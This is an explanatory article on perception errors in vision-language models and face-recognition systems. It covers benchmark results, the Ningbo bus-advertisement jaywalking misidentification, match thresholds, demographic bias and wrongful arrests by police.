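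Enlarging the important part of a picture helps some models but not others. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers on ordinary and altered images, using prompts that reminded the model of the usual answer before asking the question. GPT-5 fell from 78 per cent correct on the originals to 47 per cent on the altered images, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 71 to 47 per cent. Cropped and magnified views helped both of these 2025 models. Several open-weight models gained little from these views or did worse, even though the relevant detail was easy to see.

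### What has improved since the ImageNet classifiers

Users can now correct some of these errors themselves. Fixing a ResNet-50 that relied on snow required retraining at least its last layer, whereas a few examples in a prompt can make a vision-language model rely more on the evidence in the image. The user still has to suspect the problem first, which was also the main obstacle with the older networks.

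Some models still rely on backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal in usual and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. The tests used CLIP, a type of network that is trained to match pictures with captions and that many vision-language models have used to process images. CLIP networks classified the animals fairly well in usual surroundings and significantly worse in unusual ones. Because the photographs are real, the animals in unusual surroundings may also differ in pose or size.

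Vo and colleagues found that backgrounds affect chatbots too. When they masked out everything behind the altered animal or logo, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points. They think the background prompts chatbots to give the usual answer, but some of the gain may arise because an extra leg is easier to see against a blank background.

A vision-language model can also report an object that is missing from a picture, much as ImageNet classifiers reported hummingbirds at empty feeders. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that did this in 56 to 65 per cent of test pictures that showed an object's usual surroundings without the object. Further training designed to weaken the link between objects and their surroundings cut the rate to between 12 and 23 per cent. It did little damage elsewhere. On one set of 4,000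 questions, apparently only 14 of the 1,944 previously correct answers became wrong. The researchers built the pictures to provoke this error, but *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 different spurious correlations from existing sets of questions about real images.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

Many current failures on easy pictures have no obvious connection to a shortcut. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly from the image alone. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, solved 65.6 per cent, even though a question counted as solved if any one of three attempts was right. On counting questions it solved 27.5 per cent. The researchers had removed questions that models already answered reliably, so these figures only show where models still fail.

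One of their examples fits the pattern of the three-legged birds. A speech bubble contained the nonsense word "cirto", and four models each read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three attempts. In another example, the same models were asked how many rings in a picture matched the colour of a marked one. The answer was 106, but they gave totals from 16 to 171. This looks like a plain failure to count rather than the same pattern, because nobody has a strong expectation about the number of rings in a picture. Most people would also need some patience to get the answer right.

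*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer easy questions. Its 544 questions, some with images and some with text only, come in groups of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers tested 18 models, asking each question repeatedly.

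The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86 per cent, ranging from 81 to 92. Some drop is unavoidable under this rule, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. The stricter score is still more useful for anyone who wants to run a model unattended on thousands of pictures.

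Here too, the researchers chose questions that had caught out at least one of five models in the spring of 2026.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with questions about text and symbols. Vo and colleagues had found a related limit in 2025. Longer reasoning raised accuracy on a subset of their altered pictures to about 40 per cent, but beyond that point, still longer reasoning was associated with lower scores. Reasoning cannot recover a detail that the model failed to extract from the image.

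The exam was not designed to show why a model fails. A model that miscounts the mugs may have missed some faint steam, or it may have answered as if hot coffee always steams. To tell which, a researcher would have to show the model a matching picture in which every mug steams and check whether its answer changes.

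## Why did a street screen in China name an absent woman as a jaywalker?

On 21 November 2018, a screen beside a road crossing in the eastern Chinese city of Ningbo showed a photograph of Dong Mingzhu, with text stating that she had illegally crossed on a red light. Dong, who chaired Gree Electric Appliances, China's biggest maker of air conditioners, was not there. A camera had captured her face from an advertisement on the side of a passing bus.

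People in the city noticed the mistake and shared pictures of the screen on Weibo, a Chinese social network, according to Identity Week's *Chinese state facial recognition wrongly shames businesswoman*. The traffic police admitted the error on Weibo the same day. They wrote that the system had misidentified portraits on a bus travelling from south to north, that they had deleted the record, and that technicians had "completely upgraded the system to reduce the false recognition rate", according to the translation that the security company Sophos published in *Facial recognition traffic camera mistakes bus for famous woman* (2018). Gree thanked the police for their hard work and urged people to obey traffic rules, the South China Morning Post reported in *Facial recognition snares China's air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*.

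The basic facts are well established, because the police confirmed them and a photograph of the screen survives. Most articles about the case rely on the police post and an early report by Shen, *Facial recognition camera catches top businesswoman "jaywalking"*, so they add less evidence than the same number of independent reports would. None of them uses the system's logs.

### From a face on a bus to a name on a screen

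In June 2018, Ningbo announced that face-recognition systems at six intersections had recorded more than 7,800 cases of pedestrians and non-motor vehicles crossing on red, according to Tech in Asia's *Businesswoman in China caught 'jaywalking' because her face was on a bus* (2018). The Belgian broadcaster BRF reports that the system had been running since 2017, could look up identity-card data, and fined offenders as well as displaying them. Nobody published an audit, so one known mistake among thousands of cases is little evidence of the error rate. People noticed this mistake because Dong's face is well known in China.

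Ningbo's police never published a technical description, but officials elsewhere explained similar systems. According to Sophos, a camera in Shenzhen photographs a person's face when they enter the crossing on red, then automatically sends the photo to a screen and a police database. If Ningbo's system worked similarly, it had to detect a face while the light was red, compute a face template, search the database for a similar template, and display the result.

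The detector correctly found a face. Face detectors are trained on photographs, so they also detect printed portraits. The system's error was to treat a face in view as proof that somebody was on the crossing. That assumption is especially unreliable at a road junction, because traffic drives over the crossing while pedestrians have a red light. Buses therefore carry advertisements past the camera just when the system is checking for jaywalkers.

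There was probably a second error, because the screen gave Dong's surname as "Ju", along with part of an identity number. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition system in China mistakes bus ad for jaywalker* suggests that the system also mistook her for another person. Miller (2018), in *Chinese Facial Recognition System Confuses Bus Ad For Jaywalker*, calls the name a misspelling. That seems less likely, since Ju and Dong are different surnames and software that had found Dong's record would presumably have copied the name from it. A faulty database entry could also explain the wrong surname.

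If so, the screen showed Dong's face with a stranger's details, and the stranger was also wrongly accused. The published accounts do not identify anybody called Ju or report whether that person was fined. False matches have had worse consequences elsewhere, including wrongful arrests.

More accurate matching would not have prevented the false accusation. It would have made the accusation more convincing by putting Dong's real name beside her picture.

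### What could the police have fixed in a day?

The South China Morning Post reported that the police would upgrade the system, while Shen, BRF and Sophos reported that the police had already upgraded it. The translated statement supports the second version. But the police announced the upgrade on the day of the error, and Engadget pointed out that it was unclear what they could have done about this problem.

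Within hours, technicians could have raised the similarity threshold, blocked Dong's face, or set the software to ignore part of the picture. Adding a test for whether a face belongs to a living person would normally take much longer. A higher threshold would fit the stated aim of reducing false recognition, and it might have prevented the match with "Ju". But a clear photo in an advertisement can match the person it shows even at a strict threshold. The police published no test of the upgraded system, so it is unknown whether another bus could have caused the same error.

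### Checks that would have caught it

The simplest check uses the size and height of the face. Once technicians have measured a fixed camera's position and angle, software can calculate roughly how large a head should appear at each point on the crossing. This check would reject many oversized portraits with little computation, but a life-size face printed at head height would pass.

Software can also check that the face belongs to a body with feet on the road, and pedestrian detectors can already do most of this. The check would miss some real offenders, because people often cross in groups and hide each other's legs from the camera. An advertisement showing a whole person could pass the check, although the feet would rarely line up with the road surface.

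A pedestrian's movement is harder to imitate. Pedestrians walk along the crossing at about 1.4 metres per second, while a bus drives across it at right angles, usually much faster, so tracking the face for a second or two would distinguish the two. The equipment for this existed at the time. Jinan's system recorded a 15-second video of each offence, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Privacy concerns Chinese cities use facial recognition software shame jaywalkers* (2017). But Ningbo's system also recorded non-motor vehicles, and a cyclist who runs a red light may travel in the same direction as a bus and nearly as fast, so to identify cyclists the software would also have to detect the bicycle.

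Depth measurement would reveal that the face was part of a flat panel. Two cameras can estimate distance from the small shift in an object's position between their images. The error is roughly

z² × e / (f × b)

where z is the distance to the object, e is the error in measuring the shift, f is the focal length (both in pixels), and b is the distance between the cameras. With a distance of 20 metres, an error of a quarter of a pixel, a focal length of 4,000 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, the result is 5 centimetres. That is too coarse to measure the shape of a nose, but easily good enough to detect that the surface around the face is several metres wide and flat. The city would have to buy a second camera for each view and keep the pair precisely aligned.

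Liveness tests check whether a face belongs to a living person in front of the camera. A phone or a bank's app can ask the user to blink or turn their head, and some devices project infrared dots onto the face to measure its shape. Pedestrians who don't know a camera is checking them can't follow such instructions. Other tests look for signs of printing or unnatural reflections, which requires a sharp, close picture. In the discussion that Miller started, John Honovich wrote that liveness detection is "pretty hard to do" with surveillance cameras that cover a large area. Motion and body checks are better suited to a street.

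A police officer checking the picture could have recognised the bus at a glance. Shenzhen's police recorded 13,930 jaywalkers at one intersection in ten months, about 46 a day, so spending 30 seconds on each would take about 23 minutes a day. Reviewers get careless when nearly every case is genuine, but this error would have been easy to spot in the full picture. It would have been harder to spot in a crop that showed only the face.

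### Publishing first, checking later

A reviewer can prevent a false alert from doing harm only by cancelling it before anyone acts on it. In the Baltimore County case, staff cancelled the false gun alert within minutes, but the principal still passed it on. A public screen makes this problem worse because the display is part of the punishment.

In Jinan, screens showed offenders' faces immediately but added names and partial identity numbers only after officers had verified them, according to Hong Kong Free Press. The South China Morning Post's *China using facial recognition technology to name and shame jaywalkers* reports that this took up to 20 minutes. Under that procedure, an officer could have kept the name "Ju" off the screen, but Dong's face would already have appeared. The accounts of the Ningbo case do not mention any review before the display, and anyone who did review the image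 missed that the face was on a bus.

Deleting the police record does not remove the image from the memories or phones of people who saw the screen. In Taiyuan, where a screen showed a child's uncovered face, police said that pictures stayed up for up to two weeks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Facial recognition in China shames jaywalking child, erupting debate*. Engadget noted that few wrongly accused people have a face as recognisable as Dong's to help clear their name.

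A Jinan officer said that jaywalking at one major intersection fell from 200 cases a day to 20 after police installed a screen. If the figures are right, far fewer people risked being run over there. But they come from the police, and they don't show how much public shaming contributed, because the police introduced fines, classes and traffic duty along with the screen. They are even weaker support for displaying names before checking them, since taking a few minutes to check would probably deter almost as many people.

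Some displays revealed less, or barely worked. Pasden (2019) found that the screens in Shanghai did not officially identify the "suspect" (*The Crosswalk Posts Have Eyes (update)*). In Shenzhen, reporters for *That's* watched people repeatedly run red lights without any reaction from the displays, one of which seemed stuck on a login page (*Website Shows Photos, Info of Jaywalkers in Shenzhen*).

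### Are the screens still legal, and still there?

Chinese cities kept using such screens after the Ningbo error. A photograph published by Human Rights Watch shows one in Nanjing in July 2019. In 2020, a new crossing in Beijing displayed offenders' faces and identity details, according to Biometric Update's *Beijing unveils crosswalk with biometric facial recognition to catch jaywalkers*. The same article reports that Jinan had begun blurring faces and hiding the middle digits of identity numbers.

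It is unclear how many of these public screens remain in 2026, but camera enforcement continues. In March, a Shanghai cyclist received a 50-yuan fine by text message for riding on the pavement, and police told him that street cameras had recognised his face, according to HuffPost's *Multado por ir en bici gracias al reconocimiento facial*. In October, Shanghai police watching live video spotted a man running in a traffic lane, stopped him in person and fined him 120 yuan for six recent offences, the news site China.com reported. Neither account mentions a public screen.

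National rules have become much stricter since 2018, though none clearly bans the displays. The National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) permits face-recognition cameras in public places only where public security requires them, and restricts the images to that purpose unless the person consents. It also forbids disclosing personal information without separate consent. Police could still argue that deterring jaywalkers serves public security and falls within their legal duties. In 2017, law professor Li Xiandong had already questioned the legal basis for exposing people who commit minor offenses.

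The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), in China Daily's English version, deals more directly with the Ningbo error. Authorities must review camera recordings before using them as evidence for a penalty, and must let the accused person respond. If they publish a penalty decision and later revoke it, they must withdraw the publication within three days and explain why. An unchecked picture of a bus could not justify a fine today. But the review requirement covers evidence for penalties, so it is less clear whether it applies to a screen that displays a face before any formal decision.

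The strongest restriction on the screens is probably Article 22 of the *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System*, in force since 1 April 2025. It requires anyone who lawfully publishes footage from public security cameras to strictly protect faces and other sensitive details if publication could harm a person's legitimate interests. Showing an unblurred face beside a name would be hard to reconcile with that rule. But the police both operate the jaywalking systems and supervise compliance with the regulations.

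The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) require face-recognition equipment in public spaces to have clear signs and a public-security purpose. They have no article on display screens and do not require a check that a face belongs to someone who is present.

### The moon and a lorry full of traffic lights

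Vision systems in cars have made similar errors. In July 2021, a Tesla owner, Jordan Nelson, posted a video on Twitter in which his car's display repeatedly showed a yellow traffic light where a low, yellowish moon hung over the road. He wrote that the car kept trying to slow down. A month earlier, another driver's video had shown a Tesla following a lorry that carried unlit traffic lights, while the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights along the open road.

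Both videos are good evidence of what the displays showed, but weaker evidence of how the cars drove. The main evidence that the car slowed in the moon case is Nelson's description. The lorry video shows that the car drew the lights on its display, but does not establish that it treated them as signals it had to obey. Neither case has an official investigation to compare with the Ningbo police's admission, and two clips cannot show how often such errors occur.

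The software misclassified the moon as a traffic light. It correctly labelled the traffic lights on the lorry, but they were cargo. The lorry error is closer to the Ningbo case, where the camera captured a real likeness of a face and the system mistook it for a person on the road.

Motion could have exposed both errors. A traffic light 100 metres ahead and five metres above the camera appears about 3 degrees above the horizontal. After the car has driven 50 metres, the angle is nearly 6 degrees, while the moon's angle hardly changes. The lights on the lorry moved along the road at the speed of traffic, which installed signals never do. A map of known traffic lights would also help, but a car that relied on it completely could miss a temporary signal at roadworks. Engineers have good reason to design a car to respond to even a doubtful traffic light, because running a real red light is usually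 more dangerous than slowing for the moon. A jaywalking camera can require much stronger evidence, since if it rejects a real offender, the police lose only a small fine.

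## Why do accurate face-recognition systems still accuse the wrong people?

The best face-recognition software rarely confuses two people in a single comparison. But police systems make millions or billions of comparisons, so even a tiny error rate produces false matches, and officers have sometimes arrested people based on one. A correct match can also lead police to an innocent person if police misunderstand how the face got into the picture. Ningbo's system made a similar mistake when it mistook a face printed on a bus for a pedestrian.

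### One threshold, three jobs

A face template often contains several hundred numbers. Software commonly compares two templates, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity score is close to 1 when two templates, the lists of numbers that represent the faces, follow the same pattern. Two photographs of one person never give identical templates, because the light, the angle and the person's age differ, and some strangers look very alike. Scores for the same person therefore overlap with scores for different people. Raising the score required for a match reduces false matches but makes the system miss more of the right people.

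Whether a threshold is strict enough depends on how many comparisons the system makes. If p is the probability that photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and n is the number of comparisons, the expected number of false matches is n × p. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table assumes that p is one in 10 million.

| Task | Comparisons | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
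|---|---|---|---|
| Checking one claimed identity, as a phone does | 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001% |
| Searching 180,000 photographs for an unknown face | 180,000 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| Searching 19 million photographs for an unknown face | 19 million | 1.9 | 85% |
| Scanning 100,000 passers-by against a watch list of 2,000 | 200 million | 20 | Almost 100% |

Britain's Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, as Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The formula treats every comparison as independent, but real comparisons aren't, because relatives look alike and one person may have several photographs on file. NIST, the US standards institute, directly measures how error rates change as a database grows, according to ID Tech Wire. Even so, the formula shows why a threshold that is very safe for a phone can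 be far too low for a national database.

### A best candidate, whether or not the culprit is there

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) distinguishes two ways to search a database. In "identification", the software returns only faces that score above a threshold. In "investigation", the threshold is zero and the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces for a person to examine. If the culprit is not in the database, an investigation search still returns other people's faces, and in a very large database the most similar one may look a lot like the culprit.

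The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec software that British police use to search the national database. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. With no minimum similarity score, the top candidate was the right person in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. This near-perfect result covers only searches for people who were in the database, and any candidate returned for someone who wasn't there was wrong.

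The next table shows the laboratory's results with a threshold applied. The last four columns give the percentage of searches that returned a false match when the person was absent.

| Threshold | Right person found (%) | False match, all (%) | Black women (%) | Black men (%) | White women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
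| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 38.5 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 71.6 | 26.8 | 14.9 |

At a threshold of 0.85, the software gives a false match in one test search out of 500. The national database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, so by the formula above, the same threshold would give a false match in roughly one search in five. If the culprit were on file in half of all searches, about one in six of the searches that returned a match would point only to innocent people. If the culprit were on file in a tenth of them, the share would be nearly two thirds. These estimates are rough, but they show that judging a match requires knowing how likely the culprit was to be in the database.

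The test photographs were also sharp and well framed. Pictures from a shop's security camera are usually worse, which tends to lower the scores of correct matches.

### Who appears in the false matches

A false match in a database search harms people already on file, who may become suspects, rather than the person in the searched photograph. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the photograph, so the high false-match rate for Black women means that other Black women turn up as suspects.

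When the National Physical Laboratory searched for equal numbers of people from each group and set the threshold at 0.7, Black women made up 37 per cent of the false top candidates, compared with 20 per cent with no threshold. When it weighted the searches to match the people police arrest, Black women's share fell to 9 per cent, because police arrest far fewer women than men. The choice of whom to search for can therefore affect the mix of false suspects more than the software's bias does.

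Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced it. According to Wilding and Boffey, the share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56 to 14 per cent, forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. We can't tell from the drop alone how much the police lost. Many of the people no longer flagged may have been innocent, since a higher threshold removes a larger share of false matches than of correct ones. But if the photographs were poor, many correct matches would also have scored too low. Checking what became of the earlier leads could have settled this, and would have been a better basis for the decision than counting them.

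The Home Office has bought replacement software that did well in independent tests and showed no significant bias. It had expected to introduce the software in 2026 but now plans to offer it to police forces next year, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

By then, it was already well established that error rates differed between groups. In 2019, NIST found that many algorithms gave 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces in comparisons of two photographs. Newer products vary a lot, and old ones stay in use. Biometric Update's *NSW Police abandons Cognitec's facial recognition* reports that in a more recent NIST test, a Cognitec algorithm misidentified West Africans almost seven times as often as Europeans. Its highest false match rate was 0.538 per cent, for West African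 women aged 65 to 99. At that rate, comparing one such woman with 1,000 others would give about five false matches. Police in New South Wales had used Cognitec's software since 2011 without buying the company's updates.

The leading products are now extremely good at ranking possible matches. In NIST results from August 2025, software from the American company ROC searched 1.6 million faces and failed to put the right person first in just under 0.001 per cent of searches, according to Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests*. NIST normally prints such rates as fractions, so the real figure is probably just under 0.1 per cent. The photographs were taken at border lanes and kiosks, and the right person was on file in every search counted, so the result doesn't show how often the software would name someone else when the right person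 was not on file.

### Which error rate describes the Western Australian trial?

Scanning a street is a different task, because police already know whom they want. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment, describes how the Metropolitan Police in London do it. Cameras capture the faces of people walking through a marked-out zone, and software alerts officers if a face matches a watch-list photograph. The officers compare the two images and decide whether to approach the person. The system immediately deletes the biometric template of any face that doesn't match.

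Police in Western Australia tested such a system from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with cameras on or near marked police vehicles. The table compares the interim figures, cited in Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, with the final figures from the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*.

| | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | More than 905,000 | 1,380,882 |
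| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Incorrect alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Incorrect alerts as a share of faces | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Incorrect alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The force publicises errors as a share of faces scanned, which is about one in 153,000. This figure suits somebody who wants to know how likely they are to be mistakenly stopped when they walk past the cameras. An officer who has just received an alert needs errors as a share of alerts, which is about one in 32. There were so few errors that the improvement since the interim report may be luck.

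If everyone ran the same risk, a person who passed the cameras 250 times in a year would have about a 0.16 per cent chance of a false alert that year. But the risk is uneven, because most people don't resemble anyone on the list, and a person who does may set off the system repeatedly.

Neither percentage measures how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia argued that the force should also count how many of its 122 arrests end in convictions, according to UA.News' *Western Australia Police scanned 1.38 million faces in trial*. That would help show whether the arrests were worthwhile, but it is a poor measure of matching because a court can acquit someone the camera identified correctly.

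### When hardly anyone on the list walks past

The share of wrong alerts depends on the crowd as well as the software. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026. The system gave one alert, and it was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The share of wrong alerts was therefore 100%, although the system gave fewer false alerts per face than the one in Western Australia. Both forces have used NEC's NeoFace M40 software.

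This seems to have happened because almost nobody on the list passed the cameras, or because the system missed those who did. The Western Australian system gave about 205 correct alerts and 6.5 false ones per million faces. If wanted people had been a hundred times rarer in the crowd, correct alerts would have fallen to about two per million, while false ones would have stayed at 6.5. About three quarters of all alerts would then have been wrong, even with the same software and threshold.

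Britain's national limit therefore looks generous. It requires fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces, according to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026). A system at that limit would have produced about 1,380 false alerts in Western Australia, nearly five for every correct one. British forces already do far better than the limit requires, so it gives the public very little protection.

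### London's ten false alerts

In the year to September 2025, ten of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 face-recognition alerts were false, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. That is 0.5 per cent of alerts and 0.0003 per cent of faces scanned. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that none of the ten led to an arrest, but eight involved Black people. The force said the sample was very small and that no imbalance was statistically significant.

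The sample is small, but the second claim is hard to accept without knowing the ethnic mix of the crowds. If 40 per cent of the people scanned were Black and everyone had the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people only about 1 per cent of the time. Chance is a plausible explanation only if around half of the people scanned were Black. The watch list may also matter. False matches usually link people of the same ethnicity, so a list with many Black people on it will cause more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

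The London figures come from a threshold of 0.6, and there is little room to lower it. An earlier National Physical Laboratory test of NEC's software found a statistically significant racial imbalance in false matches at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

### What two tests found in Essex

Essex Police use different software, made by Corsight, and commissioned two tests of it. In one, a field test by University of Cambridge researchers, 188 actors walked past police vans with working cameras. The system found only about half of those on the watch list, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. It was more likely to identify men than women, and more likely to identify Black people than others. Essex paused its deployments after receiving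 the results.

Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports a much higher rate in the National Physical Laboratory's test, where the software found 89 per cent of listed people and gave false alerts for 0.017 per cent of others. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63. The laboratory replayed footage it had also used to test other software, which makes products easy to compare. The Cambridge figure is probably closer to what the Essex vans achieved on a street.

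In the Cambridge test, four of the six false matches involved Black people, who made up 23.8 per cent of the observations. The researchers thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation but called the finding suggestive, not conclusive, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. Essex Police, who now use a threshold of 55, say that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That reads the Cambridge results too favourably, because six cases are some evidence, though too few to be conclusive.

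The force also made a basic mistake about thresholds. A campaign group pointed out that the force had said it would use "0.6 or above" to treat groups fairly, but that number came from the test of NEC's software. Similarity scores from different products are not comparable, so a threshold that is fair for one may not be fair for another.

### Shaun Thompson and his brother

On 23 February 2024, a Metropolitan Police camera near London Bridge station matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with a man on the watch list, and officers stopped Thompson. The man on the list was his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring him.

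Brothers are hard to tell apart with any match threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers included a pair of identical twins, and when the software searched for one, it never ranked the other twin's photograph above the correct one. But photographs of the two twins scored as high against each other as two photographs of one person. If only one twin had been in the database, a search for the other would very probably have returned a match. Ordinary brothers usually look less alike, but Thompson faced the same problem because his brother's photograph was on the list.

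The officers doubted the match, according to Holgate and Farbey, but they still questioned Thompson, made him prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports that he says his bank cards and passport did not satisfy them. The check worked in that nobody arrested him, but it put the burden of correcting the computer's error on him.

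Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in court and lost in April 2026. Thompson plans to appeal. The judges decided whether the policy, which the force rewrote after Thompson's stop, left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. They said they were not judging the merits of the technology, so the ruling is not evidence about its accuracy. The police had separately paid Thompson a settlement.

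### What the police gain, and what critics object to

Police defend live facial recognition mainly by citing arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 in a year, more than a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls. More than 1,000 people arrested through the system since its introduction have been charged or cautioned. Officers looking for wanted people from memory would surely have missed many of them.

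Evidence that the cameras reduce crime is weaker. During a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, police made more than 170 arrests and crime fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the year before, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Nobody can tell how much of that fall the cameras caused without a comparison with similar areas that had none.

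Critics object to the scanning even when it makes no mistakes. Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over* reports that the London police scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025, nearly all belonging to people nobody suspected. The group argues that the definition of a "crime hotspot" lets police use the cameras across most of the city. Better software cannot resolve this dispute, which is largely about privacy. The railway trial gives critics a more practical argument, since it cost more than £320,000 and used nearly 100 hours of police time, but no alert led to an arrest. In November 2026 the government announced plans for a specific law and a regulator that could suspend deployments.

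### Where the error lay in wrongful arrests

The most serious known mistakes have come from database searches in the United States, where the software has in several cases returned the wrong person. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after an incorrect match. In 2021, after another incorrect match, police in Oklahoma arrested Kimberlee Williams on a Maryland warrant for bank fraud. She spent six months in jail, although her lawyers say she had never been to Maryland. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking. The suspect in the video was visibly not pregnant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

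In Jacksonville, Florida, a sex offender using a dating app sent an undercover officer two photographs taken from another man's Facebook page. The sheriff's office ran them through a database of about 40 million mugshots and driving-licence photographs, then arrested the man in the pictures, a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that a court ordered him to live apart from his children after he posted bail.

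The software had apparently identified the man in the photographs correctly, but the police wrongly assumed that he had sent them. A higher match threshold would not have prevented this mistake, and more accurate software would identify the victim of such a theft more reliably.

The same office's arrest of Jalil Richardson, from North Carolina, is harder to classify. A deputy compared a suspect in surveillance footage with a fake identity card used to sell a stolen car, and the software named Richardson with a reported score of 85 per cent. If the card carried Richardson's own photograph, the software could have identified the photograph correctly even though someone else had used the card. If the photograph was of someone else, the software mistook that person for Richardson. Either way, the score does not mean there was an 85 per cent chance that he was the suspect.

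Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent six months in jail after her arrest in July 2025 over bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. Police in West Fargo had a licence for the face-search service Clearview AI, and a detective in neighbouring Fargo used its result to seek a warrant. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* summarises her complaint, in which she alleges that she had never been to North Dakota, that no bank witness had identified her, and that she did not look like the woman in the surveillance video. It is unclear from the summary which picture police had searched, which matters because a search can return a good match for one image, such as a photograph on a document, while the person filmed at the bank is someone else. These are one side's allegations, but police could have checked most of them against travel and bank records before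 the arrest.

### How many cases are there?

In April 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union described Kimberlee Williams as the fourteenth person publicly known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after police relied on a bad face-recognition match. A month earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine such arrests, so the total depends on what evidence each organisation accepts. The supermarket manager's case became public later, and a strict count of false matches might exclude it because the software matched the right person.

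The true number is almost certainly higher. A case usually becomes known only if the accused person learns that police used face recognition, then sues or talks to a reporter. Someone who accepts a plea deal or is released within hours may never find out. Even in publicised cases, basic facts can be unclear. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that police arrested Richard Dillon in 2023 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's more than 300 miles from where he says he was. Biometric Update, clearly describing the same man, calls him Robert and dates the arrest to August 2024.

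British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from national database searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey. This is weak reassurance, because forces ran more than 250,000 retrospective searches in 2024 and were reporting on themselves. A software engineer, Alvi Choudhury, has since said he plans to sue Thames Valley Police after face recognition wrongly matched him to a burglar.

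Nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts. That would require knowing how many searches were run, how many led to an arrest, and how many of those arrests were of the wrong person, and no American authority publishes all three figures.

### Do human checks and corroboration rules work?

When a system flags the wrong person on the street, human review seems to prevent most arrests but not the stop. Police in Western Australia spoke to all nine people the system wrongly flagged and arrested none of them. Someone stopped on the street can usually show identification, whereas a suspect identified through a database search may be hundreds of miles away and have no chance to object until after the arrest.

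Reviewers also tend to trust the software. A study of two early British trials, summarised in Biometric Update's *Cops made poor training wheels for AI in UK face biometrics trials*, found that officers often deferred to it. In one trial in 2018 and 2019, officers judged between 33 and 100 per cent of each day's matches credible, but identity checks confirmed at most 44 per cent, and none on two of the dates. The software has improved greatly since then, and only about one in 200 alerts in London is now false, but reviewers tend to get careless when errors are rare.

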